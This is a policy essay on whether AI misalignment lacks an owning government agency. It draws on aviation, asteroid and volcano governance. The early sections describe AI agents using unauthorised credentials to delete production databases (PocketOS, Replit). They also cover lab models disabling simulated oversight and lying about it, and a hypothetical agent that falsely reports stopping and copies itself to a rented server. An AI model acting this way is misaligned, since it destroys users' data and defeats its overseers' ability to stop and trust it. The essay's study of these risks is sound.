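# Misalignment as a risk that no government agency owns

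## What misalignment is and what it means for an agency to own a risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. The problem is old in theory, but it became a practical matter for governments fairly recently, with the arrival of AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to act as well as to answer questions. They can run code, log in to other services with stored passwords, send messages and buy things, so an agent that goes about its task in the wrong way can do damage that no person planned.

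Governments deal with most dangers by assigning each one to an agency. Police investigate fraud, and consumer regulators recall dangerous toasters. An orphan risk is a danger that everyone recognises but that no institution has the job of managing. Some people who work on AI policy argue that misalignment is one. Whether they are right depends on how misalignment differs from the other ways AI does harm, and on what an agency must have to own a risk.

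### One deleted database, four causes

Suppose a small firm keeps its customers' bookings in a single database, and one afternoon the database is gone. Customers turn up and the staff can find no record of them. The database could have disappeared in at least four quite different ways, and the loss to the firm could be the same in each case.

Perhaps a criminal who wanted to hurt the firm told an AI agent to break in and wipe the data, and the agent obeyed. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Here that actor is the user, so the paper's remedies are meant to keep people like him away from dangerous capabilities by training models to refuse, watching for suspicious use and restricting the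 most capable models to vetted customers.

Or perhaps nobody wanted the data gone, and a programmer writing a script to clear out test records every night typed the name of the wrong database. That is an ordinary malfunction, since the script has no aim of its own and ran exactly as written. AI systems can fail in much the same way. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes, and their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.

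An example of the third version occurred on April 24, 2026, when a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* retells the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting some stored data. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, though Railway later restored the data. The user shared the agent's goal of a working test environment, but nobody had asked for a deletion or given the agent the key for that purpose. This is misalignment under a definition that covers means as well as goals.

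Not everyone would call the PocketOS deletion misalignment. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor run by the club of mostly rich countries, describes the agent as deleting the data "mistakenly" after misreading a routine task. Shah and colleagues reserve the word misalignment for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, although they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias that a model has picked up in training. Under their definition, the deletion might well be a mistake rather than misalignment. The agent's own explanation ("I guessed instead of verifying") supports that reading, but it is weak evidence, since a language model will produce a fluent apology whether or not the apology describes what went on inside it. The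 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines misalignment more widely, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A wider definition like this has a practical advantage for governments, because an investigator can usually work out from logs and permissions what an agent had authority to do, while it is much harder to establish what the agent knew.

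Misalignment also arises differently from a bug. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can go wrong. Sometimes the goal people set is a poor stand-in for the one they intended. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. Sometimes the model learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. In neither case is there a faulty line of code for an engineer to find and correct.

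In the last version, an engineer notices the deletion halfway through and tries to stop it. She cancels the agent's key, but it has already made itself another. It reports that it has stopped, and carries on from a rented server. This is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers have seen parts of this story in laboratory tests. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour of this kind has become a major practical obstacle to safety testing, and treats it as an early warning of loss of control. It is less clear how far the laboratory results carry over to ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical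 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It rests on models released up to the middle of 2025, so it may be out of date.

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though they are easily confused. Uuk and colleagues point out that good enough safeguards can keep a misaligned system under control. The PocketOS agent did a lot of damage but did not resist anyone who tried to stop it. People can also lose control without any system resisting them, by handing over so many decisions that nobody can check them any more, which the literature calls passive loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes accidental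 from adversarial loss of control. It proposes something like a circuit breaker for the accidental kind and escalating measures for a system that is working against its operators.

A real event can also have more than one of these causes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

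### Why nobody agrees on what loss of control covers

Legislators have begun to write "loss of control" into law without a shared idea of what the phrase covers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and hidden goals, looked for a definition that officials could use and found none (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Some of the definitions it reviewed apply only to machines more intelligent than people, while others cover any "sufficiently capable" machine. The definitions also differ in whether they concern control or oversight.

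For governments, the most important disagreement is whether an incident counts as loss of control if people can regain control. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to another case of a deleted database. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives while under an explicit freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The user could not reliably direct the agent, so on a literal reading the case fits the EU definition. But he regained control easily, so it does not fit the Safety Report's. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report now covers cases in which regaining control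 is "either extremely costly or impossible". This settles a question that Stix and colleagues had identified as open, whether a case still counts if recovery is possible but ruinously expensive, but the report's definition still differs from the EU's.

Since definitions did not help, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explain in some causal detail how an AI system might cause a bad outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or consensus definitions. They judged only 12 of these concrete enough for someone to put a price on the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

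From these they built a scale with three degrees. *Deviation* covers limited, easily contained harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent harm to everyone, such as extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues conclude that incidents like Replit's should not count as loss of control.

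That conclusion seems a little too quick. The scale has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both, so the scenarios fall along a single line. People who write scenarios about the future of AI also tend to write about disasters, so small incidents may be missing more because authors don't find them worth imagining than because the concept excludes them. Other researchers put the boundary much lower. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, 2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject rarely establish what control is. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and on its account AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and has long been able to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows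 a method from safety engineering in which control is lost whenever a system leaves the limits that keep it safe. By that standard, even the programmer's badly typed script would count. It is hard to dispute the view of a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), who called the term "poorly defined to date".

The definition matters because agencies need remits, the sets of matters they are formally charged with handling. Whoever drafts a remit needs a test that officials can apply under pressure to decide whether a case is theirs. If the test is whether people can "reliably direct" a system, every AI agent that ignores an instruction falls within the remit. If the test is whether regaining control is close to impossible, almost nothing does until there is little left to be done. Stix and colleagues worry about both errors, false alarms and missed warnings. They add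 that control may slip away so gradually that nobody can say when it was lost.

Two American texts show the difficulty. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that evaded its engineers for a week without hurting anyone would not be reportable under that heading, though it might be under the one for models that deceive their developer. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, also lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, but it does not require injury and its definitions section does not explain the phrase. An official using the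 EU wording would expect a report about PocketOS, while one using the Safety Report's would not. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, recommends that laws specify which of the three degrees they mean, because each calls for different obligations.

### What it takes to own a risk

An agency usually owns a risk because a legislature assigned it, often after a disaster. Concern among the agency's staff is not enough. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation is a good example of what ownership involves, partly because ownership has also gone wrong there.

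To own a risk, an agency first needs a **mission** that names it. The law directs the FAA to promote the safe flight of civil aircraft, so its officials cannot say that a crash is another department's responsibility. A general duty to protect the public does not have this effect, because many agencies share that duty and each can assume that a given danger belongs to another.

An agency needs legal **powers** to carry out its mission. The FAA must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, and the agency can ground aircraft it has already approved, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Legislators have to specify such powers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, provides for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and gives that official 180 days to set minimum requirements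 for developers' risk plans and write the rules for licensing the outside organisations that would check them.

Owning a risk also requires **information**, specifically a right to be told about problems. An aircraft manufacturer that finds certain dangerous defects must report them to the FAA, normally within 24 hours. SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Without such a duty, officials depend on someone choosing to talk. The public learned about the PocketOS incident because Crane wrote about it on X, and about the Replit incident because the user whose data had vanished also wrote about it publicly.

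**Capacity** means budget and staff, and the staff need expertise as well as numbers. The FAA employs over 40,000 people, but it left much of the detailed work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Reviews after the two crashes found that the agency's engineers had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both. The FAA had the legal powers it needed, but not enough people who could judge what Boeing was telling them.

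The last element is **accountability**, which means someone has to answer for failure. The president appoints the FAA's administrator and the Senate confirms the choice. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress called in the agency's leaders to explain themselves, and in 2020 a House committee published a report that blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. The committee could blame the FAA because certifying aircraft was clearly the agency's job.

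An agency can have some of these elements and lack others, sometimes by design. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, has a clear mission, expert staff, and access to the wreckage and records, but it cannot order an airline or manufacturer to change anything. It makes recommendations, which the FAA may decline. Keeping investigation separate from regulation leaves the investigators free to find fault with the regulator.

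In other cases, the gap is something the law leaves out. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports and sends the legislature an anonymised summary each year. The committee's analysis lists no power to halt a model. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours, but must decide for itself which authority that is.

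## Orphan risks and why governments neglect rare catastrophes

Under SB 53, an AI developer with an emergency must work out which authority to tell. An orphan risk has no such authority. Officials may worry about it, and government scientists may study it, but none of them has the first of the five elements of ownership, a mission to address it.

The word "orphan" has a longer history in policy than the phrase "orphan risk." An orphan well is an abandoned oil or gas well with no solvent owner to plug it. An orphan drug treats a disease so rare that companies see little profit in developing it. Rare catastrophes often lack both a responsible party and anyone with a reason to address them. The phrase "orphan risk" has no settled meaning. In Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020), a guide for entrepreneurs, it covers risks that conventional risk management handles badly, such as changing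 attitudes to personal data, though a company could own all of these. *Risk Governance Deficits* (Graham, Habegger and Cleeland, 2009), written for the International Risk Governance Council, offers a closer match. It distinguishes deficiencies, where some element of governance is lacking, from failures, where people do not act or act without success, and orphan risks are deficiencies.

People can easily mislabel a risk as an orphan when its problem is something else. In 1970, for example, the threat that spray cans posed to the ozone layer was unknown and needed research. Nobody could have told an agency to prevent it, because chemists only worked out in 1974 that the gases in the cans could destroy ozone.

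Governments have assigned other risks to a body but given it hardly any staff. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps which international bodies deal with which global catastrophes. At the time of writing in 2019, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty had around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no system of inspections.

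Too many agencies can also claim the same risk. In 2023, two American regulators sued the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one treating a token called BUSD as a security and the other treating it as a commodity. A court or legislature can settle that kind of dispute by defining each agency's jurisdiction, but that would not help with a risk that neither agency wants to be responsible for.

In the Australian state of Victoria, each agency answers to its ministers for the risks it faces, including those that matter to the whole state. *Managing State-significant Risks*, an audit of this arrangement by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, found that the state's framework did not properly explain what agencies were responsible for and that departments did not coordinate with each other. Making each agency answer for the risks it faces works well enough when a risk threatens one department,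 but when a risk threatens all of them, it has the same weakness as a general duty to protect the public.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The best-known explanation of why such risks go unattended comes from Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes how rare catastrophic risks are misperceived and mismanaged. The name comes from a different problem, the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so they all add cows and ruin the pasture.

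The neglect of rare catastrophes, or the "tragedy of the uncommons", differs from the tragedy of the commons mainly in how much warning people get. Wiener (2005) had already used the phrase in *Book Reviews*, when discussing a book on catastrophe by the American judge Richard Posner. A shared resource usually runs down gradually. Fish become scarcer and more expensive, people notice, and quite often they set up rules in time. Wiener's examples of success included the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging gases. With a large asteroid, there may be no worsening trend to observe before the impact and nobody able to learn from it afterwards.

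Governments deal with plenty of uncertain risks by trying something and adjusting it later. That method fails if the first serious error leaves no chance to adjust. Wiener therefore argues that the best case for acting in advance rests on the inability to learn from experience rather than on uncertainty.

He names three mechanisms that lead people to neglect these risks. The first is the *unavailability heuristic*. Psychologists have long known that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a plane crash in the news makes flying seem more dangerous. If a catastrophe has not happened in living memory, there is no example to recall. Wiener (2010) connected this to politics in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a talk at the OECD. Governments tend to act on a risk after a crisis has alarmed the public, but an extremely rare catastrophe is not preceded by such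 a crisis.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term *mass numbing* for the way people's concern tends to grow more and more slowly as the number of deaths rises, and can even shrink. If people valued every life equally, they would care ten times as much about ten times as many deaths, and they might care even more than that, since very large losses can bring down a whole society. In an experiment that Slovic ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave roughly twice as much money as people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans.

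The third mechanism, *underdeterrence*, is about incentives more than perception. Courts and regulators deter dangerous behaviour by threatening to punish it. In the 2010 talk, Wiener gave two reasons why this threat may not work for a catastrophe. A company that expects a government bailout, as large banks did before 2008, has less reason to be careful. And if the disaster is bad enough, it may destroy the institutions that would be punished or would impose the punishment. He also listed short-termism, meaning that prevention brings few financial or political rewards soon enough to matter to the people who would have to pay for it.

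A short term in office can weaken a minister's incentive to prepare for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would kill 10 million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, about six times the number who die on Britain's roads. But a minister who serves for four years has only about a 0.4% chance of being in office when it happens (1 − 0.999⁴).

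Suppose she pays for a programme that halves the risk. It saves 5,000 lives a year on average, which would be good value at almost any plausible price. The chance of a disaster during her term falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. With or without the programme, there will almost certainly be no disaster while she is in office, so voters will see the programme's cost but not its benefit. Her successors cannot check whether it worked either, because even at the original risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, it takes nearly 700 years for the chance of a catastrophe to reach 50%.

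The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, also argues that success in preventing a catastrophe is invisible, and adds that the people with most to lose from extinction cannot vote because they have not been born. Leigh contrasts extinction with house fires. About 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers can price the risk and governments can decide how many firefighters to employ. Human extinction has never happened, so they have no similar record to work from.

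But Leigh's account of Covid suggests that experience may not be enough. SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all served as warnings in the previous two decades, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Most countries also had a public health agency responsible for pandemics. So neither a memorable example nor a responsible agency guarantees that a government will prepare. Governments are even less likely to prepare for an orphan risk, but assigning it to an agency would remove only one of the obstacles.

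Wiener also points out that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. With familiar frightening events, such as terrorist attacks, the public is typically more concerned, and experts think the danger exaggerated. This difference helps resolve an apparent contradiction that Wiener raised in 2005. Posner had argued that people disregard unlikely disasters, but Slovic and others had found that people sometimes overrate rare and dreaded risks. Both can be true if people's concern depends on whether they can picture an example. Because only specialists are alarmed about rare catastrophes, legislators are less likely to create or enlarge an agency to deal with them, since they usually do so in response to alarmed voters.

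Posner's calculations show how public indifference can affect expert estimates. He assumed that people would pay almost nothing to avoid an extremely unlikely catastrophe, so he valued each life lost to one at only $50,000, when the US government was using about $7 million. Posner accepted that economic theory does not support so low a figure. He used it to show that his argument held even on unfavourable assumptions, and he still estimated the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion.

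Governments should still be selective about which possible disasters they spend money on. Wiener pointed out in the same review that the lower the probability they consider, the more scenarios there are, until setting priorities becomes nearly impossible. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. According to the 2016 paper, such trade-offs can themselves be catastrophic.

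Giving each risk an owner may not be enough, because an agency responsible for one danger has little reason to count the dangers that its precautions create for others. In 2010 Wiener proposed that oversight bodies at the centre of government, such as the White House office that reviews new regulations, weigh those dangers and prompt agencies to act on rare catastrophes they were neglecting. In a later essay, *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, he urges governments to look for measures that reduce several risks at once.

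### Why agencies leave gaps

Public indifference explains why politicians do not demand action. It is less obvious why no agency volunteers, since bureaucrats have a reputation for trying to expand their agencies' responsibilities, and a neglected risk would seem to give them an opportunity.

In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the American legal scholar William Buzbee argues that when many governments and agencies could act on a problem but it matches the jurisdiction of none, the opportunity to regulate is itself a kind of commons. Urban sprawl is one example. An agency that acts first has to pay for the expertise, confront whoever benefits from the status quo and take the blame for mistakes, while the others share the benefit if it succeeds. So each waits, and the opportunity to regulate is underused, unlike the herders' pasture, which was overgrazed. Citizens who want something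 done also don't know whom to lobby or vote out.

Buzbee's theory implies, oddly, that adding potential regulators can make a gap more likely. It also explains why the number of agencies with some relevant power is a poor test of whether a risk has an owner. A dozen agencies might each be able to act on a small part of a problem and each have sound reasons to leave it alone.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies want autonomy most, and will turn down extra work and even extra money to protect it. The staff of a good agency have a sense of mission, a shared view of what its central task is. This makes them work hard at that task but treat others as distractions. Wilson advised executives to avoid work that differs much from the organisation's core work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug investigations for decades, partly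 because he feared that the money involved would corrupt his agents.

Wilson's argument implies that a legislature can write a new duty into an agency's founding law without making it part of the agency's mission, because the staff can go on rewarding and promoting people for the old duties. It also suggests that preparing for a rare catastrophe is especially unattractive to ambitious officials, since it gives them no cases won or patients cured, and perhaps one enormous failure.

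### Asteroids found an owner and large volcanoes did not

For most of the twentieth century, only a few interested astronomers looked for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Asteroid impact is now a clear example of an orphan risk that acquired owners. In July 1994 telescopes around the world watched the fragments of a comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Four years later NASA committed to finding, within a decade, 90% of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across. In 2005 the US Congress made detecting near-Earth objects one of NASA's legal purposes and told the agency to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020.

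NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. Its inspector general had already criticised the programme in 2014 for having a single executive manage a loose collection of projects, even though the budget had grown tenfold in five years to about $40 million. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. As with the FAA and the 737 MAX, an outside reviewer could find fault because the law had assigned the job to NASA.

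*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) describes two international groups, linked to the United Nations, that work alongside NASA. The International Asteroid Warning Network pools observations and issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, starts to consider ways to deflect an object if it is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years.

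These arrangements had their first real test in 2025. A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. By January 29 astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 1.3%, and the UN's space office notified every member state. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to destroy a city. The mission planners met, decided it was too early to design a mission, and kept watching. The estimated chance rose to 3.1% and then, as more observations came in, fell to 0.004% by February 24. The episode shows that people can follow a procedure before they know whether a threat is real, provided someone has already set the thresholds.

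Even so, no one fully owns the asteroid risk. The planning group can advise governments but cannot order anyone to launch a spacecraft. Rhodes and Kemp add that the system could suffer badly if a major partner such as NASA withdrew, and that hardly anyone in it plans for what to do if an asteroid hits.

Governments have not given very large volcanic eruptions comparable attention, although they are much more common. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that globally catastrophic eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, and asteroid impacts with similar effects once in several hundred thousand years. Somewhat smaller eruptions can also do worldwide damage. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, harvests failed the following year in Europe and North America. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, writing in *Nature* in 2022, put the chance of another eruption of that size this century at one in six. That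 is roughly 0.7% over a minister's four years, close to the invented example above.

Rhodes and Kemp found no global organisation with a mandate to manage volcanic risk and no standard international system of alert levels, although many organisations study volcanoes. The US Geological Survey monitors them and sends experts to help other countries in a crisis, a world association links 80 observatories in 33 countries, and nine advisory centres track ash clouds for airlines. Rhodes and Kemp also noted that some dangerous volcanoes lack adequate monitoring. UNESCO's programme on geological hazards mentioned super-eruptions as a threat to humankind but did not appear to be doing any work on them. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers supervolcanoes, but it is a national planning law and does not make any international body responsible for them.

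Wiener's psychology alone does not explain the difference. Shoemaker–Levy 9 gave people an example of an impact without anyone dying, and in 2013 a meteor over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. But eruptions are far easier to picture than asteroid impacts. They are on the news every year, and in 2010 a modest one in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace. If memorable examples were enough, volcanoes would have had an owner first. Familiarity may even make governments less likely to assign one, because the existence of so many observatories gives the impression that someone is already managing the risk.

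The agencies' ability to act on each hazard seems to have mattered more. A spacecraft can push an asteroid off course, as NASA showed in 2022 when it crashed a probe into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes, but nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, says that better detection has reduced the catastrophic risk from both asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is more convincing for asteroids. Astronomers have now found more than 96% of the estimated number over a kilometre across, and an object found decades ahead can be moved. Warning of an eruption lets people leave the area, but it doesn't keep ash and sulphur out of the atmosphere or save the next year's harvest.

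The work on asteroids also suited an existing agency. NASA already built telescopes and spacecraft, so planetary defence was close enough to its mission to avoid the resistance that Wilson describes, and Congress could set a target with a number and a date. The work that a huge eruption would require is spread across agencies, which makes it an example of Buzbee's regulatory commons. Geologists would give the warning, but most of the deaths would come from hunger, and food reserves are managed by agriculture ministries, which do not see eruptions as their responsibility. The only global consequence with a dedicated warning service is ash in the path of aircraft, where an industry with money at stake wanted the information.

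Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but they are evidence against the idea that governments assign owners to the worst risks first. If governments went by frequency alone, they would have assigned an owner to eruptions well before asteroids. The Global Challenges Foundation makes a similar comparison between asteroids and the possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. A 1% chance of an asteroid impact triggers an international response, but no comparable mechanism exists for the collapse, which the foundation considers far more likely than 1%.

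### How policymakers see it

Most writing on this subject infers what officials think from what governments do, but *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people whose work involved policy on AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest came from companies and civil society. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. They covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and the obstacles to governing them well.

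Nathan and Hyams found widespread doubt among their interviewees that existing arrangements would work. One person who had written AI policy was not sure what the international response would be if AI rapidly developed dangerous capabilities. Several interviewees thought that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after something had happened, as the United States did with terrorism after September 11, and that by then it would be too late.

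The explanations Nathan and Hyams give for the neglect fall into two groups. Some obstacles come from deep political conflicts, such as competition between states and the pressure of elections. Others are closer to accidents. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything except the next thing. Nathan and Hyams conclude that part of the problem is that catastrophic risks are "deprioritised almost by accident". Clearly assigning responsibility for these risks might well fix accidental neglect, but it would do much less about an arms race between states.

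Vocabulary was another obstacle. One interviewee said talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested the more familiar phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years he could mention the subject to a general without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". These accounts fit Wiener's claim that concern is concentrated among experts, although people who work near a problem are also the most likely to think that others neglect it.

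Nathan and Hyams say that their interview study cannot support general claims about all policymaking. They began with contacts they trusted and asked those people to suggest others, so the group may have been more sympathetic to the subject than policymakers in general. Not all of the interviewees worked directly on catastrophic risks, and the Covid pandemic began partway through the study.

The interviewees generally did not ask for new government bodies. They did not bring up commissions for future generations, a favourite proposal among academics, on their own. One health security expert said that bureaucratic turf battles and mission creep would defeat any "lovely system" designed from above. Many put more faith in professional standards, research funders and well-placed individuals. One interviewee described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that an aspect of catastrophic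 risk deserved more attention. The member had no real interest in the subject, but the aide changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on it.

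## The argument that misalignment has no owner, premise by premise

The congressional aide who changed a few words in a directive got money for a neglected risk without any agency asking for it. People who want an owner for misalignment doubt that such efforts last. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments keep up their work on a risk only when some agency has that risk in its mission.
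2. Agencies' missions cover wrongdoers, hostile powers and dangerous items, injured customers, or single sectors of the economy.
3. Misalignment fits none of these missions. It has no ill-intentioned person behind it, it arises inside the developer, often before the model's release, and it can harm any sector.
4. Governments therefore neglect misalignment, though they do not neglect misuse.

No single author makes all four claims. The argument combines the work of several people, who were writing about different problems.

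In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed eight "Risk Ownership Units" in British government departments, with a deputy national security adviser accountable for them all. The AI unit would have three officials and about £260,000 a year. That was half the budget of the unit for biological risks, although Ord thought unaligned AI about three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

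Ord's case was about extreme risks in general. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published on The Strategist, an Australian defence think tank's commentary site, claims that AI falls between existing missions. Australia's crisis framework lists hazards and gives each one a lead minister and a plan. The closest match for an AI incident is a cyber incident, which the framework defines as an event affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour rather than a break-in, so officials could follow the wrong plan and involve the wrong people. But the article applies the same reasoning to misuse, such as a chatbot coaching someone through making a biological weapon, which also involves no data breach.

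*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers better support for the contrast with misuse. It aims to work out what a government would need to be able to do in 28 imagined AI crises, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. In the pilot, existing institutions could partly cope with AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, but not with loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitutes. The pilot is too small to settle much. It covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the full list, and the researchers supplied the ratings themselves, at most two for each.

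### Effort without an owner

Britain has done a good deal of work on loss of control, though no law requires it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 lists this work. In November 2023 the prime minister launched what is now the AI Security Institute, which has one team working on alignment and another on preventing AI systems from undermining human control. The government later commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study emergency preparation. In October 2025 the head of MI5 said his service was thinking about AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The institute survived a change of government in 2024, so its support did not depend on one prime minister.

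A defender of the first premise could answer that the institute is itself an agency with misalignment in its mission. That answer preserves the premise but undermines the conclusion, because misalignment would then have at least a partial owner in Britain.

But the British effort looks fragile. By the time of the Lords briefing, the government had published neither a bill to put the institute on a statutory footing nor the binding rules for leading developers that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. Later in 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department responsible for AI in his first week and divided its work among three others, according to *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Prime ministers can rearrange departments fairly freely, so even a whole department protects work on a risk less than a statute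 would.

In the United States, a crisis prompted the effort. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding security holes to release to the public. A month later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that leaders across the government were "spooked", but that disagreement among officials and preparations for a summit with China were holding up a response. The CNN reporter Hadas Gold writes in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the Commerce Department then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, because the department feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Gold also reports that in June the White House set up a voluntary programme to review powerful models before release.

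So a government can act forcefully on AI without having settled which agency owns the problem. But the export controls are weak evidence about misalignment, because they were temporary and mostly motivated by fear of what people might do with the model.

Ord warns in his evidence that preparation generally increases after a disaster and then fades. Governments often tighten financial regulation after a crash, for instance, and relax it before the next one. One policymaker whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that a policy area becomes harder to cut once it has resources and some internal coherence, which is roughly what an owner provides. But another, a senior epidemiologist, said it was very hard for even Public Health England or the US Centers for Disease Control to get steady funding from year to year, and those agencies plainly owned the risk of epidemics.

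An owner therefore seems neither necessary for work on a risk nor enough to guarantee it. The first premise is more believable as the weaker claim that such work is more likely to continue after the alarm has passed if it is somebody's job. The conclusion then has to be about likelihood too.

### Assignment by cause and assignment by consequence

The list of missions in the second premise is incomplete. Governments also have agencies for earthquakes and infectious diseases, which involve neither a wrongdoer nor an injured customer. Reactor accidents are even more like misalignment, because nobody intends them, they begin inside the operator's plant, and the fallout can harm farms, hospitals and almost anything else downwind. The United States has an agency for these too, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down.

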